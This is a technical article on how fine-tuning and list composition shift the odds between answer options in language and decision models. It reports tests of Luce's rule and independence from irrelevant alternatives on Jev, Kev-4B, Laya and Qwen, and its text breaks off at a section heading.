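Fine-tuning shows a model a question with the desired answer and adjusts its parameters to make that answer more likely. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln P(C) when the desired answer is C. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, use the fact that the gradient of this loss on each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. The target is 1 for C and 0 for everything else. If the logits are free to move independently, a step of size *s* therefore has these effects:

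- C's logit rises by s(1 − p_C).
- A's logit falls by s × p_A.
- B's logit falls by s × p_B.

Subtracting B's change from A's gives the change in the log-odds of A to B:

−s(p_A − p_B)

The more likely of the two old answers loses more, so the odds move towards 1 to 1. The table compares a step of size 1 with an update that gives C the same probability but follows the ratio rule.

| | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
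|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 2 to 1 |
| After one cross-entropy step | 0.413 | 0.279 | 0.308 | 1.48 to 1 |
| Same rise in C with the ratio held | 0.461 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 2 to 1 |

Two more steps take C to 0.71 and the odds to 1.22 to 1. The large step size of 1 doesn't cause the drift, since the odds still fall to about 1.56 to 1 if many tiny steps take C to about 0.31.

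Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so C was already a known possibility. Even so, evidence relevant only to C should have left the odds at 2 to 1.

The drift in the odds comes from pushing the other logits down. If only C's logit rose, C would take probability from every other token in proportion to that token's probability, as *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows, so the odds between the other tokens would stay the same.

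Training a model against an answer reverses the sign of the update. From the same starting probabilities, a step of size 1 against C lowers C to 0.03 and raises A to 0.71. It also lowers B from 0.30 to 0.26, although ruling out C should make both A and B more likely. The odds of A to B rise from 2:1 to 2.7:1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simple classifier, the most likely of the remaining answers always gains probability, while less likely ones may lose it.

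### What happens in real networks

In a real network the logits are not free but depend on shared parameters, so a change made for one answer also moves others. Ren and Sutherland account for this with a kernel that measures how strongly learning one example affects the logits for another. In their example of handwritten digits, teaching a network that an image is a 4 also raises the probability it gives to 4 for images of 9s, which look similar. In the same way, if C resembles A more than it resembles B, training on C could raise A's logit and shift the odds between A and B in A's favour, contrary to the simple formula.

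They also fine-tuned six small language models on 5,000 questions with preferred answers and regularly checked the log-probabilities of various other answers to 500 of those questions. Rephrasings of the preferred answer became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even though the models never saw them paired with the question being tested. The study does not report odds, but the difference between two average log-probabilities is an average log-odds. The odds between answers the models were not being taught for a question must therefore have changed.

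More direct evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, remove the edited answer's token, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compare this distribution before and after editing. They measure the change by KL divergence, which would be zero for a reverse Bayesian update because the distribution would stay the same. After 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, the divergence was 8.97 nats for a method trained with cross-entropy. The share of a typical old alternative, relative to the other alternatives, had therefore fallen by a factor of nearly 8,000 (a geometric average). The 3,000 edits also interfere with one another, so this figure is much larger than the effect of teaching one answer.

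KLOD adds a penalty for changing this distribution, which is in effect a reverse Bayesian constraint, and stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 0.85. The divergence fell to 0.147, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.16, and both KLOD and plain cross-entropy still got more than 99% of the edited answers right. In Llama, the edit carried over to rephrased questions less often with KLOD than with plain cross-entropy, 47% of the time against 56%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it carried over more often with KLOD, 68% against 55%.

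A different training target can also preserve the odds. Xie and colleagues analyse targets that put part of the probability on the desired answer and spread the rest over alternatives. Suppose 0.2 goes to C and the remaining 0.8 is split in the original model's proportions, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The target is then 0.48 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.28 for C. A model that reaches it again has odds of 2 to 1 between A and B, even though the first training steps changed them. This works only if the target uses a frozen copy of the original model. If the 0.8 is instead split according to the model's current probabilities, that part of the target contributes nothing to the update, and the method is just cross-entropy with smaller steps.

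Reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model has a similar end point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that the best possible result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B earn the same reward, they get the same multiplier, so the odds between them don't change. Training that stops early may not reach this result.

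### Scoring each option separately

There is a simple way to restore stability for options in a prompt, which is to keep the options from seeing one another. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, write the two designs as

- separate scoring: s_i = f(x, q, c_i)
- joint scoring: s_i = g(x, q, c_i, C)

where *x* is the text, *q* the question, c_i the option and, in this notation only, C the whole list. With separate scoring, a new option cannot affect the scores of the old ones. Softmax then adds one more term to the shared sum, exactly as unmasking a token does, and the odds hold. In the test by Rajput and colleagues, one added option moved the log-odds of a separate scorer by at most 0.03 nats, against 0.7 or more for a language model with all the options in its prompt.

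Odds can be stable without being right. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about each option and gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Dividing each probability by their total gives odds of 2 to 1, while applying softmax to them gives about 1.5 to 1. Neither result changes when another option is added, so we can't use stability to decide which one represents the model's belief. Scoring options separately also has the same problem with clones as Luce's rule.

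Some questions can be answered only by looking at the whole list of options. Li, Shi and colleagues give the example of picking the median, which is 5 for the list 2, 5 and 8 but 2 for the list 2, 5 and 1. A scorer that rates each option separately gives 2 and 5 the same scores both times, so it must get at least one of the lists wrong. The odds of 5 to 2 ought to change here, because the meaning of "5 is the median" depends on the other numbers. A diagnosis is a fairer test of reverse Bayesianism, because "the battery is flat" means the same thing whichever other faults are on the list.

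## Jev: one added option in a pre-registered test

Nobody outside the company TypeSafe knows how its decision model, Jev, scores listed options. Rajput and colleagues therefore had to measure whether its odds hold when a new option is added.

TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), promises "calibrated probabilities" with every answer. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. Calibration describes an average over many answers, so a model can be calibrated even if its odds for a single text depend on which other options are listed.

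*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) collects what is public about Jev. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's architecture or training data. Jev accepts at most 255 options per question and returns probabilities in steps of 0.01. It also gives slightly different answers to identical requests, so any test has to separate the effect of an added option from random variation.

### The texts and the added options

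The texts came from three public datasets. The researchers took 1,000 customer messages to a bank from BANKING77, which has 77 possible labels, and 1,000 requests to a digital assistant from CLINC150, which has 150. They also used 500 news items from AG News, which has only four topics, as a control.

A is the label the dataset marks as correct. To find its strongest rival, B, the researchers showed Jev the full list of labels in two random orders and took the wrong label with the highest average probability. They used these answers only to pick B. Jev's accuracy in this step was 82% on BANKING77, 91% on CLINC150 and 87% on AG News.

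The researchers then asked about each text with only A and B on the list, and again with one of five kinds of option added. The examples here are made up. In them, a customer writes that a new bank card has not arrived, A is "card arrival", and B is "lost or stolen card".

| Added option C | How the researchers chose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A label from another dataset | Sports |
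| Random | Any other label from the same dataset | Exchange rate |
| Similar to A | The label closest in meaning to A | Card delivery estimate |
| Similar to B | The label closest in meaning to B | Compromised card |
| Paraphrase of B | B in other words | Card missing or stolen |

The researchers used a small language model to measure similarity. The paraphrase is a clone, and the main clone analysis excludes 69 paraphrases that were closer to A than to B.

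The order of a list can affect a model's answer, so the researchers ran the A–B list in both orders, three times each. They ran each three-option list in all six orders and repeated the two orders with C last. This took 46 calls per text, or 115,000 for the 2,500 texts. Four other experiments and a final check for drift brought the total to 299,463 calls, which cost less than seven dollars. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the texts, the analysis code and the rules for judging each hypothesis before the first measurement.

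### Separating a shift from noise

The outcome is the log-odds of A to B, with a small constant added to each probability:

L = ln((P(A) + 0.005)/(P(B) + 0.005))

The constant keeps the logarithm finite when Jev returns exactly zero, as it sometimes does. Rajput and colleagues average L over the two orders of A and B. The shift, ΔL, is L with C on the list minus L without it.

Steps of 0.01 are coarse when one option has nearly all the probability. Going from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49 changes L by 0.04 nats, but going from 0.99 and 0.01 to 1.00 and 0 changes it by 1.1. The researchers therefore measured shifts only on *contested* texts, where A and B both received at least 0.05. These 647 texts were about a quarter of the total, and the researchers did not measure how far the odds move on the easier ones.

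Noise alone can make a plain average of absolute shifts look like an effect. Suppose C has no effect, but random variation gives ΔL a standard deviation of 0.16 nats. The average of ΔL will be close to zero, but the average of its absolute value will be about 0.13 nats, because absolute values cannot cancel out.

Subtracting the average absolute difference between identical calls does not reliably fix this, because some lists may be noisier than others. If the noise in L has a standard deviation of 0.10 with two options and 0.14 with three, subtracting the two-option noise still leaves a false effect of about 0.02 nats. Averaging signed ΔL avoids both problems, but a shift of +0.3 on one text and −0.3 on another would cancel out.

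The researchers' solution is the *squared excess*:

y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2

Here n₃ is the difference in L between two runs of the same three-option list, and n₂ is the same for the two-option list. Let *d* be the true shift, and let v₃ and v₂ be the variances of the noise in L for the two lists. On average, ΔL² equals d² + v₃ + v₂. Each repeat difference contains independent noise from two runs, so n₃² averages 2v₃ and n₂² averages 2v₂. Subtracting half their sum from ΔL² therefore leaves d² on average.

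The squared excess for a single text can be negative, so only its average over many texts is meaningful. The square root of that average is the root-mean-square (RMS) systematic shift. For example, if ΔL has an RMS of 0.26 nats and the noise has an RMS of 0.16 nats, the systematic shift is √(0.0676 − 0.0256), or about 0.20 nats. On simulated data with no real shift, the squared excess averaged zero, while the difference of absolute values was too high.

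An RMS gives extra weight to large shifts. A value of 0.20 could mean a shift of 0.20 nats on every text, or a shift of 0.40 nats on a quarter of them and none on the rest.

### What one added option does

Every kind of added option moved the odds. The signed shifts in the table are averages over BANKING77 and CLINC150, and a positive shift is a move towards the right answer. The last column covers only BANKING77.

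| Added option | RMS shift, BANKING77 | RMS shift, CLINC150 | RMS shift, AG News | Signed shift, C last | Signed shift, C first | Probability C took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 0.1% |
| Random | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Similar to A | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 1.0% |
| Similar to B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 1.3% |
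| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.56 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 10.4% |

In the two main datasets, the RMS shifts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52 nats, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The shifts were statistically significant for all ten combinations of option and dataset after correction for multiple tests.

The unrelated option is the cleanest test of the ratio rule because a label like "Sports" cannot be right for a message about a bank card and gives no hint about whether the card is late or lost. Jev gave such options an average probability of 0.1%. Its probabilities came in steps of 0.01, so most calls must have returned zero for them. Under the ratio rule, A and B should each have lost a thousandth of their probability, leaving their odds unchanged. Instead, their log odds moved by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, enough to move a probability of 0.66 to about 0.70 or 0.61.

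These shifts have almost no common direction. The average signed shift for the unrelated option is +0.05 nats, so most of the RMS of 0.20 comes from texts that moved in opposite directions, and no single correction could remove it. This also explains how Jev's odds can change while it stays about as accurate and well calibrated as before. Its accuracy was 85.5% with two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% with three.

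The similar options showed a clearer pattern. An option similar to B took its share mainly from B, a *similarity effect* that moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.12). This result rules out an attraction effect on average, in which the new option makes B look better, as can happen in choices between products or candidates.

But similarity is at most part of the explanation, because an option similar to A should have moved the odds away from A. It had no detectable effect when it came last, and when it came first it moved the odds towards A by 0.10. A few of the similar options may also have been defensible answers. Claude, acting as a reviewer, flagged 4 in a sample of 300, and the researchers estimate that about 15 remain among the contested texts. That could slightly inflate the shifts for similar options but not the shift for "sports".

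The label names alone are not responsible for the shifts. They were a possible cause because *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports that decision models tend to follow an option's name over its definition. Rajput and colleagues tested this possibility on 200 texts by giving the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving the label text into the description. For options similar to B, the RMS shift was 0.32 nats with neutral names and 0.29 with the original ones.

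The researchers measured noise by sending identical requests, but adding an option also makes the list longer and changes its wording. Some of the 0.20 nats may therefore reflect sensitivity to any edit of the list rather than to a new possibility. The odds failed to hold either way. Changing the wording of the list without adding an option could separate the two explanations.

The effect is small for a user who only wants the top answer. Across all the BANKING77 texts, adding one option other than the paraphrase changed the top answer 5–6% of the time, compared with 1% when an identical call was repeated. On contested texts, it changed the top answer 14–16% of the time.

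### Paraphrases, buses and elimination by aspects

The paraphrase of B caused the largest shift, but the odds of A to B should change in this case, as Debreu's objection to Luce's choice rule explains. In Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer's version, a traveller can choose between a train, a red bus and a yellow bus, and picks each half the time when offered any two. Luce's rule must then give all three the same strength, so it predicts one third each when all three are available. But if the buses are essentially the same, the second bus takes half of the first one's share and nothing from the train. Blavatskyy (2023) describes a version with a car instead of a train.

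Amos Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, a theory of choice from 1972, can produce this result. A person picks one feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. They repeat this until one option is left. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to start with "runs on rails" or "runs on the road". Starting with rails leaves only the train, so the train keeps its probability of 1/2. Starting with the road leaves both buses, and a minor feature such as colour then decides between them, so each gets 1/4.

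The two theories therefore make different predictions when the added option is a clone. The table applies both to Jev's average probabilities on 547 contested texts, with the paraphrase listed last.

| | A | B | Paraphrase of B | B and paraphrase together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – | 0.344 |
| Luce, equal strengths | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.344 |
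| Jev | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.360 |

Luce's rule predicts a probability for A of 0.656/(0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344), or 0.49. A's probability hardly changed, which fits elimination by aspects. But the paraphrase took only about a third of the probability it shared with B (0.124 of 0.360), and elimination by aspects predicts half. The log-odds of A to B rose by 0.365 nats, about 53% of the ln 2 (0.693) that a perfect clone would cause under elimination by aspects. The log-odds of A to B and the paraphrase together fell by 0.110, whereas Luce's rule predicts a fall of 0.693 and elimination by aspects predicts no change. Under the rules the researchers had set in advance, the result was "intermediate".

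Reverse Bayesianism restricts only the total probability of B and its paraphrase, not how the two split it. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a set of consistency tests for decision models, also requires that a clone and its original together get the probability the original had alone, but adds that they should split it equally. An equal split makes sense for an exact copy, but a paraphrase may fit the text better or worse than the original. In a quarter of the texts, Jev gave the paraphrase more probability than the original.

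The top of the study's headline range, 0.52 nats, is therefore a poor measure of how badly Jev violates reverse Bayesianism, because much of that shift is what a sensible reasoner would do with two names for the same thing. The relevant violations are the shifts of 0.20 to 0.32 nats for the other options and the average drift of 0.11 nats in the pooled odds.

### Lists of up to 255 options

In another experiment, the researchers kept A and B at the top of the list and added more options below them, up to Jev's limit of 255 in total. They added either unrelated labels, such as emotions and types of object, or other labels from the same dataset until these ran out. The RMS shifts here are for 283 contested texts, and accuracy is for all 1,000 texts in the experiment.

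| Options on the list | RMS shift, unrelated labels | RMS shift, related labels | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Probability taken by unrelated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 85.3% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 84.7% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 1.8% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 83.0% | 3.8% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 6.8% |

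The shift grew with almost every doubling of the list and had not levelled off at 255 options, while the noise barely increased. With 255 options, the shift was about 1 nat for unrelated labels, enough to move a probability of 0.70 down to roughly 0.46 or up to roughly 0.86. A company that sets a threshold of 0.70 on a short list and then uses it on a long one could make quite different decisions without knowing it.

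The unrelated labels together still received less than 7% of the probability, so A and B did not lose much, but the remaining probability was split differently between them. Long lists of unrelated labels also shifted the odds consistently against the right answer, by an average of 0.31 nats at 255 options. With related labels, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

These results suggest that Jev's score for each option depends on the other options, since scoring the options separately and rescaling would have kept the odds fixed. Rajput and colleagues draw this inference but did not test the mechanism, which is difficult to do with a closed model. Tang and Zheng mention another possible explanation, a two-stage procedure that TypeSafe describes for questions with many options. Jev first scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. If long lists trigger this procedure,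 it could account for part of the growth in the shift, but probably not all of it, because the shift was already 0.26 nats with four options and then grew gradually. Researchers have since run a related test on Laya, an open model.

### Questions in the same call, and the yes/no remedy

A single call to Jev can contain many questions about the same text. The researchers first asked Jev to choose between A and B in a call with no other questions, and then in calls that also included either up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions or a question about A or B. The average probability of A changed by less than 0.0006 in every case.

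Jev may not read the other questions at all, so this result does not show that it can ignore irrelevant text in general. Tang and Zheng say such models are designed to answer each question without seeing the answers to the others. Feng's results for open models also support this explanation. Of 21 models, the 19 that passed every test of this kind process each question separately, while the two that failed include other questions in the text they read.

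This isolation suggests fixing the unstable odds by asking a yes/no question about each option instead of one question with many options. The ratio of the "yes" probabilities held to within 0.02 nats (RMS), even with 128 options.

Taking the option with the highest "yes" probability, however, gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than an ordinary choice from the same list (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 10.5). With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary choice. Ties occurred in only 3.9% of calls, so they don't explain the difference. The researchers had predicted that the remedy would lower accuracy by less than 2 points, so it failed by their own rule.

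The two kinds of question also give different probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev about 160 texts with three possible labels each and stated in every question that exactly one label applied. The three "yes" probabilities for each text should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. The probability of the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the yes/no question and the choice question. Comparing the alternatives may help Jev pick the best label, which would explain the loss of accuracy, but nobody has shown this.

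Yes/no questions sometimes work better than the choice question. Tang and Zheng cite a study that used Jev to simulate a population's answers. In that study, yes/no probabilities rescaled to sum to one were much better calibrated than the choice probabilities. Which readout is better seems to depend on whether the user needs the best answer or a good estimate of how likely each answer is.

### Kev-4B and an ordinary language model

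Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two small models on their own computer. Kev-4B is an open decision model, which they describe as scoring each option independently and then rescaling the scores. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is a language model trained to continue text. They put the text and all the options in its prompt and measured the probability it gave to each option's name coming next. Kev-4B was made from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, according to *Decision4Rec* (2026), but it had further training and uses a different scoring method.

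| Contested texts | Jev | Kev-4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift from one added option, in nats | 0.20–0.52 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.70–1.10 |
| Shift in A against B when the paraphrase joins | +0.37 | +0.005 | −0.01 |
| Shift in A against B and paraphrase together | −0.11 | −0.56 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy with 2 options | 72.9% | 74.7% | 54.9% |
| Accuracy with 255 options, mostly unrelated | 62.7% | 57.8% | 49.7% |

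Kev-4B behaves almost exactly as Luce's rule predicts, including the rule's mistake in the red bus/blue bus problem. Adding a paraphrase of B doesn't change the odds of A to B, but it lowers the log odds of A to B and its paraphrase combined by 0.56 nats. The rule predicts a drop of ln 2 (0.69), which halves the odds, only if the two wordings are equally strong. It predicts 0.56 if the paraphrase is about 75% as strong as the original. Kev-4B also lost the most accuracy on long lists, because scoring each option separately gives every irrelevant option some of the probability.

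Feng's tests, however, suggest that Kev-4B's options may not be fully independent in every setting. When options were added or removed, Kev-4B kept the odds within the allowed margin in 87.5% of tests, while CLM, a model that scores each option independently, did so in all of them. The margin is 0.05 in probability, or about 0.2 nats near even odds, so a model with shifts of 0.01 to 0.03 should rarely fail. Feng's questions had four options and came from different domains, which may matter.

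Qwen is the closest thing in the study to an ordinary language model. Adding one option moved its odds by around 1 nat, enough to turn odds of 2 to 1 into 5.4 to 1 or 0.7 to 1. The model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so none of this shift is random variation. Its average shift for the paraphrase was close to zero, so the large RMS shift must come mostly from shifts in opposite directions on different texts.

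This is still weak evidence about today's chatbots. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is small and has no training in following instructions. Its accuracy with two options was 54.9%, barely better than guessing. The contested texts are the ones that were difficult for Jev, so the comparison may not be fair to either of the smaller models. A model that is close to guessing may also be more sensitive to changes in the prompt. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and they found that processing several Qwen prompts at once could shift scores by up to 0.06.

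### Why the shifts do not involve awareness growth

TypeSafe says that the answer to a choice question is relative to its options, while a yes/no answer is absolute, as Li, He and Li report. "Relative" could mean that Jev's probability for each label assumes the right label is on the list. Feng reads the probabilities this way and points out that stable odds then follow from conditioning alone. Or it could mean that Jev scores each option against the others. The odds can then change when an option is added, but the numbers are no longer probabilities about the text.

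The test counts against the first reading, because no single set of beliefs about a customer's message could produce Jev's choice probabilities on all the lists. This does not show that Jev's beliefs change whenever a list grows. The yes/no answers hold steady, but they would do so whatever Jev believed, so they cannot show whether its beliefs change.

None of the added options was a discovery for Jev. It had already assigned probabilities to labels such as "exchange rate" when given the full list, and "sports" would not be new to a model that can sort news by topic. The paraphrase did not add a new possibility. Each call also started afresh, so Jev had no earlier odds to revise when C was added.

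The findings cover version 1.13.0 of Jev, short English label names, and texts with one right answer. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) uses a newer version, 1.14.0. The study did not test OpenAI's *Decisions*, a similar service. Options with full descriptions might give different results, and testing them would cost about seven dollars a run.

The study provides a useful control for a real test of awareness growth. If adding a familiar, irrelevant option moves Jev's odds by 0.2 nats, a similar shift after introducing a new concept would not be evidence of how Jev handles discoveries. An experimenter would have to add familiar options to the same questions and check whether new concepts shift the odds differently.

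## Laya: the same pair of options in longer and longer lists

Unlike Jev, Laya is open, so anyone can download it and read the code that turns its scores into probabilities. In November 2026, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar of Intel published *Rigel-Ladon*, which tracks Laya's odds between two fixed options as the list around them grows. They tested the released model and a version they had fine-tuned.

One of their questions sorts support tickets under 12 labels, such as "login", "refund" and "shipping". Another sorts requests to a human resources (HR) department under 12 labels, such as "payroll" and "leave". A third combines the two sets into 24 labels. The fine-tune had been trained on the ticket question but not on the HR question.

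A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote all the messages and their labels. Khan and colleagues kept a message only if a second call to Qwen, made without the intended label, returned the same one. A model from another family later agreed with 94% of the ticket labels and 97% of the HR labels. Results on real messages could still differ, because Laya is sensitive to style. Putting the tickets in capitals cut the fine-tune's accuracy from 93% to 77%.

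### Nested lists

For each message, the researchers shuffled the wrong labels and added them to the list one at a time in that order. The shortest list contains the right label, A, and the first wrong label, B. For a message about a forgotten password, the lists might be {password, refund}, then {password, refund, api}, then {password, refund, api, login}. All lists from the same shuffle therefore contain A and B. The researchers used up to ten shuffles per message.

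An earlier version of the study drew new wrong labels for every list length. For the same message, the wrong labels in a ten-option list might have been easier to rule out than the one in the two-option list, which would have mixed up the effect of the labels with the effect of the length.

Laya needs a new run for every list in this experiment, whereas a model that scores each option separately would need only one. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) describes one such model, Ru-Jev, and gets its results for 5 and for 18 options by rescaling the same scores.

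### Undoing the temperature

The temperature by which the released model divides its logits changes at three, six and eleven options. Suppose A's logit is 2 higher than B's in every list:

| Options on the list | Temperature | Reported log-odds of A to B | Reported odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.05 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 3–5 | 1.76 | 1.14 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 6–10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 11 or more | 0.50 | 4.00 | 55 to 1 |

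The temperature alone raises the log-odds by 2.95 nats, nearly three times the shift that Rajput and colleagues found in Jev with 255 options.

The software sets a minimum temperature of 0.50. The temperature stored for long lists is 0.1006, which would turn the same gap into odds of more than 400 million to 1. Even 0.50 makes the model far too confident. With all 12 ticket topics listed, its average confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 74%.

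Khan and colleagues therefore multiplied each reported log-odds by the temperature used to compute it, which recovers the difference between the two options' logits. The fine-tune uses a temperature of 5.0 for every list length, so changes in temperature cannot shift its odds.

The measurements for the released model stop at ten options because B's probability then falls below 0.0001, the smallest value the researchers stored. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 5 is enough to cause this, since it becomes log-odds of 10. The same limit prevents log-odds above 9.2 from being measured in full in lists of six to ten options, so the measured growth in the gap is, if anything, too small.

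### The gap grows in favour of the right label

Under IIA, the gap between A and B would be the same in every list. It grew in all six combinations of question and model:

| Question | Model | Gap with 2 options | Gap in the longest list | Change per doubling of the list (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Released | 5.3 | 6.0 (10 options) | +0.24 (0.18 to 0.32) |
| Tickets | Fine-tune | 25.9 | 28.2 (12 options) | +0.80 (0.58 to 1.02) |
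| HR | Released | 3.6 | 4.3 (10 options) | +0.28 (0.21 to 0.33) |
| HR | Fine-tune | 16.7 | 22.3 (12 options) | +2.07 (1.80 to 2.34) |
| Pool of 24 | Released | 4.3 | 5.4 (8 options) | +0.54 (0.48 to 0.61) |
| Pool of 24 | Fine-tune | 20.1 | 24.5 (12 options) | +1.75 (1.55 to 1.99) |

The researchers report that they had predicted a shrinking gap for the released model and a smaller shift for the fine-tune, and that both predictions were wrong. But their original list of predictions includes only a test of whether the change is zero.

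The fine-tune's larger figures do not show that fine-tuning made the odds less stable, because its gaps were already nearly five times as large as the released model's with two options. Relative to their two-option size, the fine-tune's gaps grew by 9% to 34%, compared with 13% to 26% for the released model. Dividing by the temperature of 5.0 also reduces the shift in the fine-tune's reported odds to 0.16–0.41 nats per doubling.

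The fine-tune's odds held better on the ticket question, where the gap grew by 9%, than on the HR question, where it grew by 34%. Training on the ticket labels may have helped, but the released model shows a smaller difference in the same direction, so the questions probably explain part of the difference.

A user of the released model sees the combined effect of the longer list and the temperature. On the HR question, the typical reported odds of A to B rise from about 6.6 to 1 with two options to 74 to 1 with ten. That is a shift of 2.4 nats, of which only 0.7 comes from the growing gap.

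### Predicting a long list from pairs

If IIA held, the answers to two-option questions would determine the answer to any question with more options. Suppose A beats B by 4 to 1 and beats C by 9 to 1. With all three on the list, A's probability should be 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/9), or 0.73. A should also be the most probable option in a long list exactly when it beats each rival in a pair. Khan and colleagues tested this by asking about every message with A and one rival at a time, and comparing the combined results with the answers to the full lists. They call this the composition test.

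| Question | Model | Accuracy on the full list | Accuracy predicted from pairs | Cases where the two agree on whether A wins | Average error in A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets, 12 options | Released | 73.9% | 74.8% | 84% | 15.6 points |
| Tickets, 12 options | Fine-tune | 92.5% | 91.9% | 94% | 9.2 points |
| HR, 12 options | Released | 83.4% | 80.6% | 87% | 15.4 points |
| HR, 12 options | Fine-tune | 86.0% | 82.8% | 91% | 22.0 points |
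| Pool, 24 options | Released | 67.6% | 65.4% | 78% | 23.0 points |
| Pool, 24 options | Fine-tune | 79.7% | 75.0% | 86% | 22.2 points |

The pairs predict accuracy to within 4.7 points but miss A's probability by 9 to 23 points. So a model can almost always pick the same winner even though its odds change with the list. This happens here because A usually leads B by a wide margin, and the change in odds tends to increase that lead.

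The winner is less stable than the accuracy figures suggest, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 22% of cases with the released model and the pool of 24, the pairwise results and the full-list result differ on whether A wins. A had beaten every rival in pairwise comparisons in 22% to 38% of the cases that the model got wrong on the full list, depending on the question and model.

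The errors in A's probability may be partly a temperature effect. The paper does not state whether the combined and measured probabilities had the same temperature, and a mismatch can change the probability a lot. For example, a gap of 5 between two logits gives A a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 5. The growing gap is better evidence that the odds depend on the list, because the researchers removed the effect of temperature before measuring the gap.

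### How fast accuracy should fall

IIA also leads to a prediction about accuracy if one adds the assumption that all wrong labels are interchangeable. Let A have logit *a* and each of the K − 1 wrong labels on a list of K options have logit *b*. Then

P(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + (K − 1) × exp(b))

Dividing P(A) by 1 − P(A) and taking the logarithm gives

log-odds of a right answer = (a − b) − ln(K − 1)

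This is a straight line with a slope of −1 when plotted against ln(K − 1), so doubling the number of wrong labels halves the odds of a right answer.

This formula gives a probability, whereas Laya always picks the option with the highest score. The two match if each option's score includes an independent random error that varies from message to message and follows an extreme-value distribution. P(A) is then the share of messages on which A scores highest. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) notes that the economist Daniel McFadden derived Luce's rule from highest-score choices with errors of this kind.

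In Laya, accuracy follows a straight line quite closely, but the slope is only 0.68 to 0.88. The 95% interval excludes a slope of 1 for five of the eight combinations of model and question, which here include a pool of 35 labels. On the HR question, both models get about 97% right with two options. A slope of 1 predicts 76% with twelve options, but the released model gets 83% and the fine-tune 86%.

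When fitted only to lists of up to six options, the line predicts accuracy on lists of 7 to 12 to within 0.6 points on average, and on lists of 16 to 24 to within 1.2. The slope from one question can also be used for another. With the slope from the ticket question and the two-option accuracy on the HR question, the researchers predicted accuracy on the longer HR lists to within 0.7 points for the released model and 0.3 for the fine-tune. The line is much less accurate on the pool of 35 labels, which mixes labels from five questions. It predicts 69% for the fine-tune on the full list, but the actual figure is 54%.

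Khan and colleagues conclude from the low slope that the rivals are not interchangeable, and note that the slope is consistent with a growing gap. But a slope below 1 is not evidence against IIA itself. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) analyses classifiers that score each label separately and so satisfy IIA. For each message, let *u* be the probability that A outscores a randomly drawn wrong label. Accuracy with K options is then the average of *u* to the power K − 1 over all messages.

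Suppose half the messages are so clear that no wrong label ever wins, and *u* is 0.8 for the other half. Accuracy is then 90% with two options and 54% with twelve, which gives an average slope of 0.84. This slope is within Laya's range even though IIA holds exactly. It is low because accuracy on the clear messages stays at 100% however long the list gets.

### Why Jev's odds moved the other way

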